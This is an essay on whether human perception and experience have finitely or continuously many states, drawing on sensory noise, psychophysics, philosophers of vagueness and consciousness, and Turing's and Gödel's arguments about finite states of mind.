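Some precision is lost before light reaches the eye. Light comes in packets, called photons, which arrive at random times. If a patch of paper sends an average of 10,000 photons to a receptor during a glance, the actual number will typically differ from that average by about 100, or 1%. In dim light, with an average of 100 photons, it will typically differ by about 10%.

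The receptors add noise too. Daylight vision depends on about six million cells in each eye called cones, which turn light into a continuously varying voltage. The voltage ranges over about 100 millivolts, and Zheng and Meister put the noise at about 1 millivolt, which is roughly how much the voltage varies when the same light shines repeatedly on the same cone. A cone can therefore signal about 100 distinguishable levels at any moment, or about 7 bits. Its voltage can change about 20 times a second, and the standard formula for a noisy channel gives a capacity of about 270 bits per second per cone, or 1.6 billion for all six million. The optic nerve, which carries the signal to the brain, has a capacity of at most about 100 million bits per second, so the retina has already discarded or compressed most of that information.

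Beyond the retina, most neurons communicate through brief, nearly identical electrical pulses called spikes. Only their number and timing can carry a message. Timing looks like a loophole for the argument from perception, because a moment in time is a continuous quantity. According to *Information processing in living systems* (2014), the most information that a spike can carry, when spikes are rare, is about

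log₂(e / rΔτ) bits

where *e* is about 2.718, *r* is the average number of spikes per second and Δτ is the precision with which neurons can produce and detect the timing of a spike. A neuron that fires four times a second with a precision of 4 milliseconds could send about 7 bits per spike. Every tenfold improvement in precision adds 3.3 bits, and as Δτ shrinks towards zero the number grows without limit. So one perfectly timed spike, read by a perfect receiver, could transmit an exact real number.

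Measurements on many types of neuron show that each spike carries only 1 to 4 bits of information, because the same stimulus doesn't produce the same spikes each time. A neuron that fires 25 times on average may well fire 20 or 30 times. *The time–intensity uncertainty principle in vision* attributes the limits on judging both brightness and duration to this variability in the early visual areas of the brain. Pooling a hundred independent neurons cuts the relative error to a tenth, but no finite number of neurons can remove it.

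Gustav Fechner and Wilhelm Wundt disagreed about whether thresholds measure perception. Fechner took Weber's law to be a law of perception and inferred that perceived magnitude grows with the logarithm of the physical magnitude. Wundt took it to be a law of judgement, as *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* recounts. If Wundt was right, Maria might perceive lengths much more finely than she can compare them, and her 3.3% would measure only her comparisons. That could be true up to a point, but noise in the light and the receptors limits perception as well as judgement, because later stages of the brain can't recover a distinction that the eye has already lost.

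A defender of the argument can still retreat. Noise doesn't reduce the number of possible states. If some quantity in Maria's brain varies continuously, it has an exact value at each moment, even when that value is the length of the line plus a random error. But this is a different claim from step 2, which paired each exact length with its own mental state. With noise, the same line gives Maria different states on different occasions, and the state she has when she looks at a 10.1-centimetre line could equally have come from one of 10.2 centimetres. Her perception might have an exact value, then, but it would not be a perception of the line's exact length. (Later sections discuss whether such values could matter to a mind, and what a noisy system can compute.)

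### Whether the mind represents real numbers

Some psychologists hold that brains contain real numbers. Gallistel, Gelman and Cordes argue in *The Cultural and Evolutionary History of the Real Numbers* that humans and other animals inherited a system for reasoning with real numbers that is older than language, and that whole numbers came to dominate only when people started putting numbers into words.

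Much of the evidence comes from rats. In one kind of experiment, a lever appears and pressing it produces food only after a fixed delay, say 20 seconds. On some trials no food comes, and the rat starts pressing a little before the 20 seconds are up and stops a little after, which shows when it expected the food. With a delay of 40 seconds, the start and stop times vary about twice as much, as Weber's law predicts. When rats have to press a lever a certain number of times instead, the number of presses varies in the same way.

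Rats also seem to put durations and numbers on one scale. Warren Meck and Russell Church trained rats to choose one lever after a two-second noise and another after a four-second noise, and then played them sequences of ten to twenty short bursts. The rats responded to about ten bursts as if they had heard two seconds of noise, and to about twenty as if they had heard four.

Gallistel and colleagues think the pattern of mistakes reveals how the brain stores these quantities. A computer stores 15 as 01111 and 16 as 10000. If one digit flipped at random, the computer might confuse 15 with 14, 13, 11 or 7, but never with 16. Rats confuse neighbouring numbers, as a device would if it stored numbers as noisy voltages.

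The argument is good evidence against plain binary storage with random flips, but much weaker evidence for real numbers in the mathematician's sense. The three psychologists use the term somewhat differently, for magnitudes that the brain can add, subtract, multiply, divide and put in order, and that can stand for continuous quantities as well as counts. All of that is possible with limited precision. A slide rule multiplies lengths, for example, though nobody can read one to more than three or four digits. The psychologists' evidence even depends on imprecision, since the noise distinguishes a stored voltage from a stored string of symbols.

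*Core systems of number* (2004) takes the opposite position, that only some human adults represent real numbers, while infants and other animals share a system for approximate magnitudes. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a rat may have an internal quantity that grows with the length of a delay without having any concept of the square root of two.

Clarke and Beck, in *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, defend a view between these two. The number sense is the ability, which humans share with many animals, to estimate how many things there are without counting, and it is quite coarse. In *Effects of Presentation Type and Visual Control in Numerosity Discrimination*, average Weber fractions ranged from 10% when people saw all the items at once to 25% when they saw them one after another under stricter controls. Clarke and Beck reply to critics who think that anything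 so imprecise can't represent numbers at all. They argue that the number sense represents whole numbers such as 7 and fractions such as 3.5, but not irrational numbers such as √2.

If they are right, the number sense does not help the argument from perception, because there are only countably many fractions and all of them are computable. Their critics mostly argue that the number sense represents even less. *Sizes, ratios, approximations* (2021) objects that the evidence supports only ratios and positive whole numbers, because a ratio is a relation between two quantities, whereas a fraction is a size in its own right. *The number sense represents multitudes and magnitudes* (2021) argues that sensing a collection of objects explains everything that sensing its number would explain.

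Discrimination experiments alone can't determine whether people represent magnitudes with only fractions or with all the real numbers. Every irrational number has fractions arbitrarily close to it, so an observer with any margin of error would behave identically either way. Clarke and Beck therefore have to argue from what the system does, for instance whether it compares proportions. Showing that it also represents irrational numbers would require a task that people could not perform without them.

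The philosopher Jacob Beck argued in *Perception Is Analog* (2019) that the best explanation of Weber's law is that perception is analog. On this view, the brain represents larger magnitudes with larger magnitudes of its own, and the noise grows in proportion. Nearby magnitudes are therefore easy to confuse, and the range of confusion widens as they increase.

But Weber's law has other possible explanations. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* derives it from how options suppress one another while the brain chooses between them, which would make it a fact about decisions, as Wundt thought. A digital system can also produce proportional errors. A calculator that keeps only two significant figures rounds both 101 and 104 to 100, and both 1,010 and 1,040 to 1,000, so its errors grow with the size of the number. This also weakens the argument from the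 rats' mistakes, since rounding causes mix-ups between neighbouring numbers too.

Even if Beck is right about Weber's law, his conclusion doesn't require a continuum. He accepts that an analog representation can change in steps, as the stack of coins does. Maria's perception of length could have a few hundred steps or a few billion, and a finite list would cover them all.

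## Whether experience is continuous

A defender of step 2 can accept everything psychologists have measured and still hold that lines of 10.1 and 10.1000001 centimetres give Maria different experiences. Thresholds limit what people can compare and report, but experience might still vary smoothly below them, even if noise keeps it from tracking the line's exact length. The measurements don't rule this out, but the defender still needs a positive reason to believe that experience varies smoothly.

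### Lines that match and lines that don't

Suppose, for simplicity, that Maria always sees a difference of more than 3 millimetres and never sees a smaller one. Lines A, B and C are 10, 10.2 and 10.4 centimetres long. To her, A looks the same length as B, and B looks the same length as C, but C looks longer than A. A relation is transitive if it always carries over along such a chain. "Is exactly as long as" is transitive, but "looks the same length as" apparently isn't.

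This makes experiences hard to count. If lines that look the same always gave Maria the same experience of length, A and B would give her the same experience, as would B and C, and so A and C would too. But she can see that A and C differ. So at least one pair that she can't tell apart must give her two different experiences, which is the kind of hidden difference the defender needs.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman held that two lengths look the same only if every third length that matches one also matches the other. Lines of 10.1 and 10.1000001 centimetres fail this test, because Maria can tell a line of 10.40000005 centimetres from the first but not from the second. That line is slightly more than 3 millimetres longer than the first and slightly less than 3 millimetres longer than the second. The same reasoning applies to any two different lengths, so on this criterion every exact length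 would have its own look, and there would be a continuum of hidden differences rather than one.

*The Phenomena of Vagueness* (Delia Graff, 1997) recounts Michael Dummett's objection that this proved too much. He imagined an observer who can distinguish only four positions in the whole visual field. Under Goodman's criterion, even this observer's visual field would contain a continuum of apparent positions.

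Real thresholds aren't sharp either, which is a further problem for Goodman's criterion. The device described earlier adds a random error to a length and rounds the result to the nearest centimetre. If its errors rarely exceed 2 millimetres, it will nearly always report a 10.2-centimetre line as 10 and a 10.8-centimetre line as 11, but it will report a 10.5-centimetre line as 10 about half the time and as 11 the other half. The 10.5-centimetre line will often match each of the others, although they will hardly ever match each other. So matching can be non-transitive even when there are only two possible outputs. If we applied the criterion to how often things match, it would imply that this device has a different look for every exact length.

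Even finite estimates of the number of experiences may be too high. People can distinguish well over a million coloured surfaces side by side, and most philosophers infer that there are over a million colour experiences. Papineau (2015), in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, suggests that vision instead has two mechanisms. One sorts single surfaces into perhaps a hundred categories (an illustrative figure). The other detects that neighbouring surfaces differ, without first determining how each one looks. In a row of orange patches, the two end patches could then differ visibly while neighbouring patches did not, even though every patch looked the same when seen alone.

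Some evidence supports this split. People can reliably tell apart only a few dozen colours when they see them one after the other, though poor memory might explain that. Some patients with brain damage say everything looks grey, yet they easily see the border between two surfaces that differ only in wavelength. Papineau makes the case only for colour. If length worked the same way, Maria could have far fewer experiences of length than the 210 or so steps she can distinguish between 1 centimetre and 10 metres.

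### Thirty patches from red to orange

Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, argued in her thesis and again in *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001) that "looks the same as" is transitive after all.

Graff's main example is a row of thirty colour patches in which each patch looks the same as its neighbours, but the first looks red and the last looks orange. It seems a truism that if two patches look the same and one looks red, the other looks red too. But applying this truism twenty-nine times, starting from the red patch, leads to the conclusion that the orange one looks red. Graff kept the truism and argued that nobody has good reason to believe such a row exists. Comparing the patches two at a time does not prove that it does, because patch 15 may look one way beside patch 14 and another way beside patch 16.

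She also argued that Dummett's coarse observer is impossible. Suppose that this observer can't distinguish the positions of clock hands less than 90 degrees apart, and that a clock has a translucent red hand at twelve, a yellow one at two and a blue one at four. The red and yellow hands seem to be in the same place, so they look like one orange hand. For the same reason, the yellow and blue hands look like one green hand. The yellow hand would then have to appear in two places at once. If human observers differed from this one only in degree, the same absurdity would arise for us with hands much closer together.

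This is a good argument against an observer with a perfectly sharp threshold, but not against a noisy one, who would see the yellow hand together with the red one on some glances and with the blue one on others.

If people can distinguish only finitely many positions, as Graff holds, then a moving object passes through finitely many apparent positions, and its apparent motion must consist of tiny jumps. So either nobody ever sees continuous change, or people have infinite powers of discrimination. Graff thought it more sensible to deny that we see continuous change, but a defender of step 2 has to accept the infinite powers.

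Graff gives the defender some help, however, by distinguishing how things look from what people notice about how they look. A friend's lightened hair may look different from yesterday even if you don't notice until she tells you. Similarly, Graff suggested, the hour hand of a clock may look as if it has moved after a short interval, although the change is too slight for anyone to notice.

Chuard and Corry reply in *Looks Non-transitive!* that the two cases are different. You could have noticed the hair, but you can't see the hour hand move in twenty seconds however hard you stare, even with nothing to distract you and nothing to forget. They propose that a thing looks a certain way to a normal observer only if the observer is able to notice that it does. Suppose nobody can notice the hand's movement in twenty seconds (a sixth of a degree) but people can notice it in forty. Then the hand looks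 the same at 0 and 20 seconds, and the same at 20 and 40 seconds, but different at 0 and 40 seconds, so matching isn't transitive.

Chuard and Corry also point out that non-transitive matching doesn't have to contradict Graff's truism. Three neighbouring patches can all look red even if the outer two look different from each other.

Their principle about noticing matters more for the argument from perception than the dispute about transitivity does. If it is correct, the extra nanometre in a line of 10.1000001 centimetres makes no difference to Maria's experience, and step 2 is false. Chuard and Corry treat the principle as the default view and don't try to prove it. But anyone who rejects it has to explain why an undetectable difference belongs to Maria's experience and not just to the nerve cells behind it. (A minute rise in her proportion of correct guesses hardly counts as noticing.)

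### Sellars's pink ice cube

Another argument for continuity starts from the smoothness of a single experience. In 1962 the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars asked how a scientific picture of the world could include a pink ice cube. Every region of the cube, however small, looks pink. A brain consists of cells, which consist of particles with gaps between them. Sellars assumed that all of a system's properties come from the properties of its parts and the relations between them, so he could not see how particles that aren't pink could add up to an unbroken expanse of pink. Philosophers call this the grain problem. Sellars concluded that a finished science would have to include something that underlies the particles and does not itself consist of particles.

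The usual reply is that an experience of something smooth need not itself be smooth. The sentence "the wall is pink all over" describes an unbroken expanse using twenty separate letters. Someone who sides with Sellars will say the analogy fails because the pink is present in the experience, not merely described by it.

Integrated information theory identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects inside a system. *Integrated information theory* (2026) describes simple model systems whose indivisible units change state in discrete steps. When the units form a grid, groups of neighbouring units overlap in the same way as the spots that a person can pick out in the visual field. According to the theory, such a grid experiences space, and a chain of units that all point the same way experiences flowing time. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) attributes the flow to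 how moments include, connect to and fuse with one another, and holds that time would feel fragmented without the fusion.

The theory is controversial, but its example is useful even to people who reject it, because it shows how finitely many separate parts might underlie an experience of something unbroken. A chain of a thousand units contains 500,500 unbroken stretches, a large but finite number.

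Even if Sellars was right, step 2 wouldn't follow, because of Lee's distinction between a continuous experience and a continuous range of experiences. Every expanse of pink we experience might be perfectly smooth even if we could experience only a hundred shades of pink.

### Separate moments or a continuous stream

Experience also seems to flow smoothly through time, but people have long doubted that it does. *Time Slices* reports that the Abhidharma, a Buddhist school, described perception as a series of distinct moments in the third century BC. The neuroscientists Rufin VanRullen and Christof Koch revived the idea in 2003.

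Much of the recent evidence comes from cases where a later event changes how people see an earlier one. If two dots of different colours flash one after the other in different places, people see a single dot that moves and changes colour on the way. The visual system has no information about the new colour until the second dot appears, so people must experience the change of colour halfway only after that.

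Michael Herzog's group in Lausanne has studied an effect that lasts longer. In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) showed eighteen people a vertical line followed by pairs of flanking lines, each pair further out, so that two streams of motion seemed to spread from the centre. Each line appeared for 28 milliseconds, and the whole sequence lasted 271 milliseconds. In some trials, the lower half of one line sat slightly to the left or right of its upper half, and people saw the same shift all along the stream. They gave its direction correctly 70% of the time, wherever in the stream the shifted line appeared. When another line had the opposite shift, accuracy fell to 47%, no better than guessing.

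Electrodes on the scalp still picked up each shift separately, roughly 200 milliseconds after it appeared. When the first line had the shift, a different pattern of activity took over at about 360 milliseconds. A similar later pattern distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Earlier experiments found that shifts merge if they fall within about 290 to 450 milliseconds of each other.

Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020), in *All in Good Time*, explain such results with a two-stage model. The brain first processes input continuously and unconsciously, and a conscious percept then occurs at a particular moment. Menétrey and colleagues consider their findings compatible with this model but acknowledge that the later pattern might reflect how people decided on an answer. Their task also required people to choose between left and right, so it can't show exactly what they saw when two opposite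 shifts merged.

*Consciousness Without Content* reports the objection that continuous models also fit the evidence for discrete perception. On one such model, consciousness at each instant draws on a sliding window of recent input. Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, reply that simple sliding windows can't explain apparent motion between two dots shown one after the other. Before the second dot appears, every window contains only the first, stationary dot, so people ought to see it standing still.

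A delay would solve that problem, however. A television station that shows live events half a second late can let a later event alter the picture of an earlier one without breaking its broadcast into separate moments. The Lausanne experiments are therefore better evidence that consciousness lags behind the world than that it is discrete. *Time consciousness* (2021) reverses the two-stage model, proposing that discrete units of unconscious processing underlie a conscious moment that flows continuously for a few seconds.

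Other researchers have looked for much shorter moments. Schneider (2018), in *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions...*, proposed that vision divides its input into moments of 100 to 150 milliseconds and registers a moving object only at its last position in each. That would explain why a flashed object seems to lag behind a moving one that is level with it. Schneider suggested that the moments might correspond to cycles of the alpha rhythm, a brain wave that repeats 7 to 13 times a second. If so, people with a slower rhythm should have longer moments and stronger illusions.

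Cottier, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence That Resting-State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism...*, tested 61 people on eight illusions and found no relation between alpha frequency and the strength of any of them. Other studies do link the rhythm to timing, including *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception* (2026). But such a link doesn't establish that experience comes in separate moments. *Subliminal visual stimulation produces behavioural oscillations* (2025) found that performance rose and fell at several frequencies, and concluded that the data could not distinguish a rhythmic boost to vision from a discrete process.

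This dispute would matter to one part of the argument from perception. If Maria has one percept every 450 milliseconds, then watching a line grow for three seconds takes her through six or seven states, not a continuum. But separate moments would not limit which states are possible. If you read a mercury thermometer once an hour, the column can still be at any height each time. Nor would uninterrupted experience require a continuum of possible states, since a lamp can shine without interruption and have only two settings. So experiments on timing can't settle whether each exact length has its own experience.

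### Taking atoms out of a conscious computer

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021), in *Against digital phenomenology*, offered an argument for smooth variation that doesn't rely on what people can see. If a digital computer has experiences because of the computation it carries out, removing one atom will typically change neither the computation nor the experience, because many physical states realise each computational state.

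Let M be the computer's experience in every detail, and suppose we remove the computer's atoms one at a time. M stays the same at first, but a computer with no atoms surely has no experiences, so at some point the loss of a single atom must end M. Pruss denies that it can be vague whether somebody has precisely M, though it may be vague whether somebody is seeing blue or purple. There must then be a sharp boundary, and its position would seem implausibly arbitrary. He tentatively suggests that functionalists should tie experiences to analog states, so that an arbitrarily small physical change could change the experience.

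Mitchell Porter raises a similar "sorites problem" for functionalist theories of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. (A sorites argument goes from a heap of sand to a single grain by removing one grain at a time.) Suppose a flash of red occurs when a thousand copies of some molecule take part in a brain process, but not when only one does. Now imagine a thousand people, the first with one copy taking part, the second with two, and so on. Porter thinks there has to be an answer to whether the person with 569 copies sees red.

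A transistor with an intermediate number of electrons may be neither clearly on nor clearly off, but engineers can ignore such cases as long as they make them very rare. Porter argues that a theory of consciousness, by contrast, must specify exactly which experience, if any, goes with every possible physical state. When a reader suggested that the amount of an experience could vary by degrees, Porter answered that each degree would still be a definite state and need an exact law.

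Porter and Pruss both worry about arbitrary boundaries but draw different conclusions. Pruss infers a continuum of states. Porter speculates that consciousness belongs to a quantum-entangled system in the brain and depends on exact microphysical properties, such as topological quantum numbers, which change in whole steps. These properties may not form a continuum, so the worry alone can't establish that there are uncountably many experiences.

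Functionalists can also deny that the boundary is arbitrary. A voltage counts as a 1 because of what the rest of the machine does with it. If losing one more atom makes the next component respond differently, the computational state has changed at that point for a reason. The exact point depends on the temperature, the condition of the next component and much else, but this doesn't make it arbitrary. Pruss argued in 2024 that whether a physical system is running a particular program seems to be a purely verbal question, while whether it is conscious is not. This objection is more serious, but it applies to any theory that defines consciousness by computation, including one that uses analog states, unless the theory has a principled way to determine which computation a system performs.

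Someone who accepts the principle that differences too small to notice aren't differences in experience can question M itself. On that principle, the detail in an experience isn't infinitely precise, and it may be vague where M ends and a neighbouring experience begins.

If every tiny physical change altered experience, as Pruss's remedy requires, noise in Maria's neurons would keep changing her experience while she looked at an unchanging line, and two people would almost never have exactly the same experience. The computer with no atoms has no experience, so unless experience fades smoothly to nothing, there would still be a sharp boundary where losing one atom turns some experience into none.

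### Whether smoothness is evidence of infinitely many states

The defender can still point out that experience seems smooth. A sunset fades without visible steps, and a thrown ball doesn't seem to jump from place to place.

Graff replied by imagining two experiences of a cursor crossing a screen. In one, the cursor looks as if it jumps between incredibly small pixels, and in the other, it looks as if it slides continuously. She argued that both would strike us as smooth. A colour spectrum might likewise look like a million narrow stripes, each very slightly different from the next, and we would still describe it as continuous. Chuard and Corry object that if the cursor appears to move continuously, then it does look continuous, in the only relevant sense of "looks". They may be right about the word, but then "looks continuous" means only that the observer can detect no steps, and that doesn't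 require infinitely many states.

De Clercq and Horsten (2004), in *Perceptual Indiscriminability*, go further and argue that finite powers of discrimination make apparently continuous change possible. On their view, the apparent smoothness results from the limits of perception, so it is hardly evidence against those limits.

A sunset would look smooth to an observer with a continuum of possible states, and also to one with a few thousand, if she couldn't tell neighbouring states apart. Both would describe it in the same way, so the description doesn't favour either the hypothesis that experience is continuous or the hypothesis that it is discrete. Apparent smoothness is good evidence that experience has no gaps large enough to notice, but it doesn't show whether there are smaller ones.

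## The finite-resolution reply: Turing, Gödel and Piccinini

According to the argument from perception, Maria has a separate mental state for every exact length her pencil line could have. The finite-resolution reply is that only finitely many of those lengths can make a difference to her mind, so exact real values play no part in it. Turing used a version of this reply in 1936 to justify his definition of a computable number, though he wasn't thinking about perception.

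### States of mind that are too close together

Turing (1936) wanted to show that his machines could compute any number that a person could work out by following rules, so he had to set limits on what a person can do in one step. The person can take in only a limited number of squares of paper at a glance and can move only to nearby squares. The person also has only finitely many symbols and states of mind available. Turing conceded that any argument for such limits is ultimately an appeal to intuition.

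Turing limited the number of symbols because, if there were infinitely many, some would differ by arbitrarily little. The limit matters very little, since a person can always write several symbols in a row, as we do when we write any whole number using only the digits 0 to 9. Long strings do take more than one glance, though. To tell whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, you have to count the nines.

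Turing limited states of mind to a finite number for the same reason. If there were infinitely many, some would be "arbitrarily close" and the person would confuse them. Nobody needs very complicated states of mind either, because a person can always write more on the paper instead.

Turing did not explain why confusing states of mind matters, but the reasoning is easy to supply. In a calculation, a state of mind determines what the person does next on seeing a given symbol. If the rules prescribe the same steps from then on for two almost identical states, one state could replace both. If the rules prescribe different steps, the person will sometimes mistake one state for the other and do the wrong thing, so no reliable method can depend on the difference.

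The same reasoning applies to Maria. Suppose that lines of 10.1 and 10.1000001 centimetres put her in two slightly different states. If none of her later memories, comparisons, judgements or movements can reliably depend on the difference, then either state could replace the other.

### How many points fit into a limited space

Infinitely many things must come arbitrarily close together only if the space they occupy is limited. There are infinitely many whole numbers, for example, but no two of them are closer than 1.

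If an observer can tell two numbers from 0 to 1 apart only when they differ by more than 0.001, then any set of these numbers that the observer can all tell from one another has at most 1,000 members. This is because the interval can be cut into 1,000 pieces, each 0.001 long. Two numbers in the same piece differ by at most 0.001, so the set can include at most one number from each piece. For an observer a million times as sharp, the limit is a billion. The limit is finite for every resolution except perfect resolution, even though each piece contains uncountably many numbers.

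In a footnote, Turing made the corresponding claim about printed symbols. He treated a symbol as a patch of ink inside a square with sides 1 unit long. The distance between two symbols is the work needed to turn one into the other by moving ink, where moving one unit of area through one unit of distance takes one unit of work. Since some symbols contain more ink than others, he added an unlimited supply of ink 1 unit to the right of the square's bottom right corner.

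For example, a square blot a tenth of a unit wide has an area of 0.01. Sliding it sideways by 0.05 costs 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Adding the same blot to the middle of a blank square costs about 0.016, because the ink has to travel about 1.58 units from the supply.

Turing stated that the symbols form a "conditionally compact space", which implies that for any given distance, only finitely many symbols can all be farther than that from one another. He gave no proof, but the method of cutting up the interval works here too. Suppose we divide the square into a million cells, 1,000 by 1,000, and describe a symbol by the fraction of each cell that is black, rounded down to a thousandth. If two symbols have the same description, we can turn one into the other by moving ink within cells, which adds less than 0.0015 to the distance between them, and bringing in or removing less than a thousandth of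 a unit of ink, which adds less than 0.0023. The two symbols are therefore less than 0.004 apart. Each cell has 1,001 possible entries, so there are 1,001^1,000,000 possible descriptions, a number with about three million digits. Someone who confuses symbols less than 0.004 apart could not use an alphabet with more symbols than that.

(The space is only "conditionally" compact because a series of symbols can close in on something that isn't a symbol. Finer and finer chessboard patterns get closer and closer to an even grey, and no set of black points is grey.)

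*Turing’s topological proof that every written alphabet is finite* (2010) proves a similar result with a different distance, based on how far any point of one symbol lies from the nearest point of the other. A speck of dust in an empty corner changes a symbol a great deal on this measure but hardly at all on Turing's, since a speck contains very little ink. The proof uses finitely many sample symbols, chosen so that every possible symbol looks the same as at least one of them, which means there can't be more visibly different symbols than samples.

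That last step doesn't follow, for the same reason that Maria's experiences were hard to count. Two symbols can each match the sample without matching each other. An observer with a resolution of 0.6 can't tell 0.5 from any other number between 0 and 1, so 0.5 could serve as the only sample, yet this observer can tell 0 from 1. We can fix this by using enough samples that every symbol is no more than half the resolution away from one of them. Any two symbols that close to the same sample then match each other. This takes more samples, but still a finite number. The same argument works for colour pictures on a canvas of a fixed size, which are closer to what Maria sees.

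### Whether states of mind are like patches of ink

Turing had no way of measuring distances between states of mind. He said only that the reasons for limiting their number were of the same kind as those for limiting the number of symbols. But a limited range isn't enough to guarantee finitely many discriminable states. Suppose a mind contains an endless row of switches, like the brain with infinitely many ingredients that Csanád considered and ruled out, and that flipping any one switch is as noticeable as flipping any other. One state has only the first switch on, another has only the second on, and so on. These infinitely many states are all equally easy to tell apart. So the number of discriminable states is sure to be finite only if a mind can vary noticeably in finitely many independent ways.

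Maria's perception of a length between 10 and 11 centimetres meets this condition because it involves one magnitude with a limited range. Her whole visual experience involves many magnitudes at once, but that only makes the finite number larger. A very large finite number of states doesn't prevent computation. Turing estimated that the computer at Manchester in 1950 had about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

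Turing also gave a version of his argument that does not mention states of mind. A person can always stop a calculation, forget it and resume later if they leave a note on how to continue. Someone who did only one step at each sitting could rely entirely on notes, and every note is a finite string of symbols. This is convincing for calculation, since anyone following rules can write down where they are, but it does not help with perception. If Maria wrote a note about how long the line looks, a defender of step 2 would say that the note left out exactly how long it looks, which is what the argument is about.

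### Gödel's objection that the mind develops

In a short 1972 note, which *Intuition and Ingenuity* (2022) quotes at length, the logician Kurt Gödel argued that Turing had made a philosophical error. He objected that "mind, in its use, is not static, but constantly developing". People understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and they keep acquiring new ones. Even if there are only finitely many distinguishable states of mind at each stage, the number may grow without limit. Gödel's example came from set theory, where mathematicians keep finding stronger axioms of infinity, which assert the existence of larger and larger infinite collections. He admitted that nobody understood this process well enough to turn it into a definite procedure.

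Something like this could happen in perception. Suppose Maria can distinguish three lengths between 10 and 11 centimetres this year, six next year, twelve the year after, and so on for ever. In any one year she has only finitely many discriminable states. Even over an endless life the total is only countable, because we can list this year's states, then next year's, and so on. A Turing machine with an unlimited tape also has countably many configurations. So even if Gödel's objection is right, it can't provide the uncountably many states that step 3 requires.

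The growth could still involve an uncomputable process, if no algorithm described how the mind gets from one stage to the next. The logician Hao Wang, who reported Gödel's views in a 1974 book, thought that this, rather than the number of states, was the crucial point. If the stages follow one another in a computable way, a computer that kept modifying itself could go through them too, with the same states as the mind at each stage.

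Another critic was Stephen Kleene, one of the founders of the theory of computability. In *Reflections on Church's thesis* (1987), Kleene denied that a growing number of mental states could affect which functions people can calculate by a definite method. He held that such a method is a fixed set of instructions that can be fully explained in a finite message before anybody starts calculating, so instructions that depend on insights nobody has had yet do not qualify. He called Gödel's idea "pie in the sky". *Intuition and Ingenuity* replies that Kleene misunderstood Gödel, who accepted Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure and wanted only to leave room for mental procedures that are effective but not mechanical. This is a fair defence, but it leaves Gödel without a worked-out example of such a procedure.

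Gödel also seems to have attacked a claim that Turing never made, namely that no mental procedure can go beyond mechanical ones. Turing was describing a person who carries out a routine calculation, which, as Sieg (2006) points out in *On mind & Turing's machines*, shouldn't expand anyone's understanding. Turing supposed only that the number of states of mind that "need be taken into account" is finite, which is compatible with there being infinitely many others. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, traces this limit to the senses of the person calculating, who has to recognise each arrangement of symbols at a glance.

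These points clear Turing of the error but make his argument less useful against step 2. If it covers only routine calculation, it can't by itself show that Maria has finitely many perceptions. The finite-resolution reply therefore needs its own evidence about perception, which comes mostly from the measurements of thresholds and noise.

### Gödel's two extra assumptions

Wang also reported Gödel's remark that Turing's argument would be valid under two assumptions. The first is that there is no mind separate from matter. The second is that the brain works basically like a digital computer or, failing that, that the observable consequences of physical laws have only finite precision. In remarks quoted in *Intuition and Ingenuity*, Gödel thought it very likely that the brain works like a digital computer and practically certain that the precision is finite, but he considered the first assumption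 a prejudice of our time.

If Maria's mental states are states of her brain, they can't differ unless her brain differs. If physical differences below a certain size have no observable consequences, no observation can distinguish two brain states that differ by less than that. Her brain has a limited size and a limited amount of energy, so, as with the ink, we could distinguish only finitely many of its states by observation. Gödel accepted all this for the brain. He avoided the conclusion for the mind only by holding that the mind is something other than the brain, a view that most proponents of the argument from perception would presumably not want to accept.

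Gödel thought that science would disprove the assumption that there is no mind separate from matter, perhaps by finding that the brain has too few nerve cells for what the mind observably does. This is at least testable. If somebody showed more discriminable mental states than their brain could have, the extra ones would have to belong to something other than the brain. But Maria's ability to distinguish a few hundred lengths is not evidence of this.

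Sieg doubts that a brain has a fixed structure and a fixed program, as a particular Turing machine does. That is a reasonable objection to comparing the brain with a digital computer, but it doesn't address the assumption about finite precision. The weak point of that assumption is the word "observable", because a limit on what anyone can observe about Maria's brain doesn't by itself imply a limit on the states it can be in. Whether nature contains exact values at all is a question for physics.

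### Imitating a differential analyser

The finite-resolution reply doesn't require the brain to be digital, and Turing came to think it wasn't. *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* traces how his view changed. In 1947 he implied that brains are digital computing machines, in 1948 he called them probably continuous, and in 1950 he flatly denied that the nervous system is a discrete-state machine.

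A discrete-state machine moves in sudden jumps from one definite state to another. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave the example of a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second and so has three states. He added that strictly no such machines exist, since everything moves continuously and the wheel must pass through every angle in between. But it is useful to ignore those angles, because small errors in such a machine don't grow. If we know its state fairly accurately now, we can predict it fairly accurately any number of steps later. Elsewhere small errors do grow, and Turing suggested that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later.

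The nervous system is more like the avalanche because it can magnify small errors, which was the basis of the objection from continuity. Turing answered that a digital computer only has to behave in the right sort of way and doesn't have to predict exactly what the nervous system will do.

He explained this with a differential analyser, a machine that solves equations using quantities that vary continuously. Some of these machines typed out their answers. If someone asked one for the value of π, it would give a figure that was slightly off, and not always the same one. A digital computer couldn't foresee the figure. But it could pick an answer at random with suitable probabilities:

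| Answer typed | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

These answers average 3.1406, with a typical error of a little under 0.01. Turing was discussing the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with hidden players and has to work out which is which. He thought it would be very hard for the questioner to tell the computer from the analyser this way.

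This holds even if the analyser's probabilities are uncomputable. Suppose it types 3.14 with a probability close to 0.55 whose digits no program can produce. The computer can still match that probability to within one part in a million, and the questioner would have to ask for π about a trillion times to notice the difference, far more than is possible in the five minutes of questioning Turing imagined.

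The same method works for Maria. If someone asks her how long the line is, she may usually say ten and a half centimetres and sometimes ten or eleven. A program that gave those answers in the right proportions would be just as hard to distinguish from her, although it has no state for the exact length.

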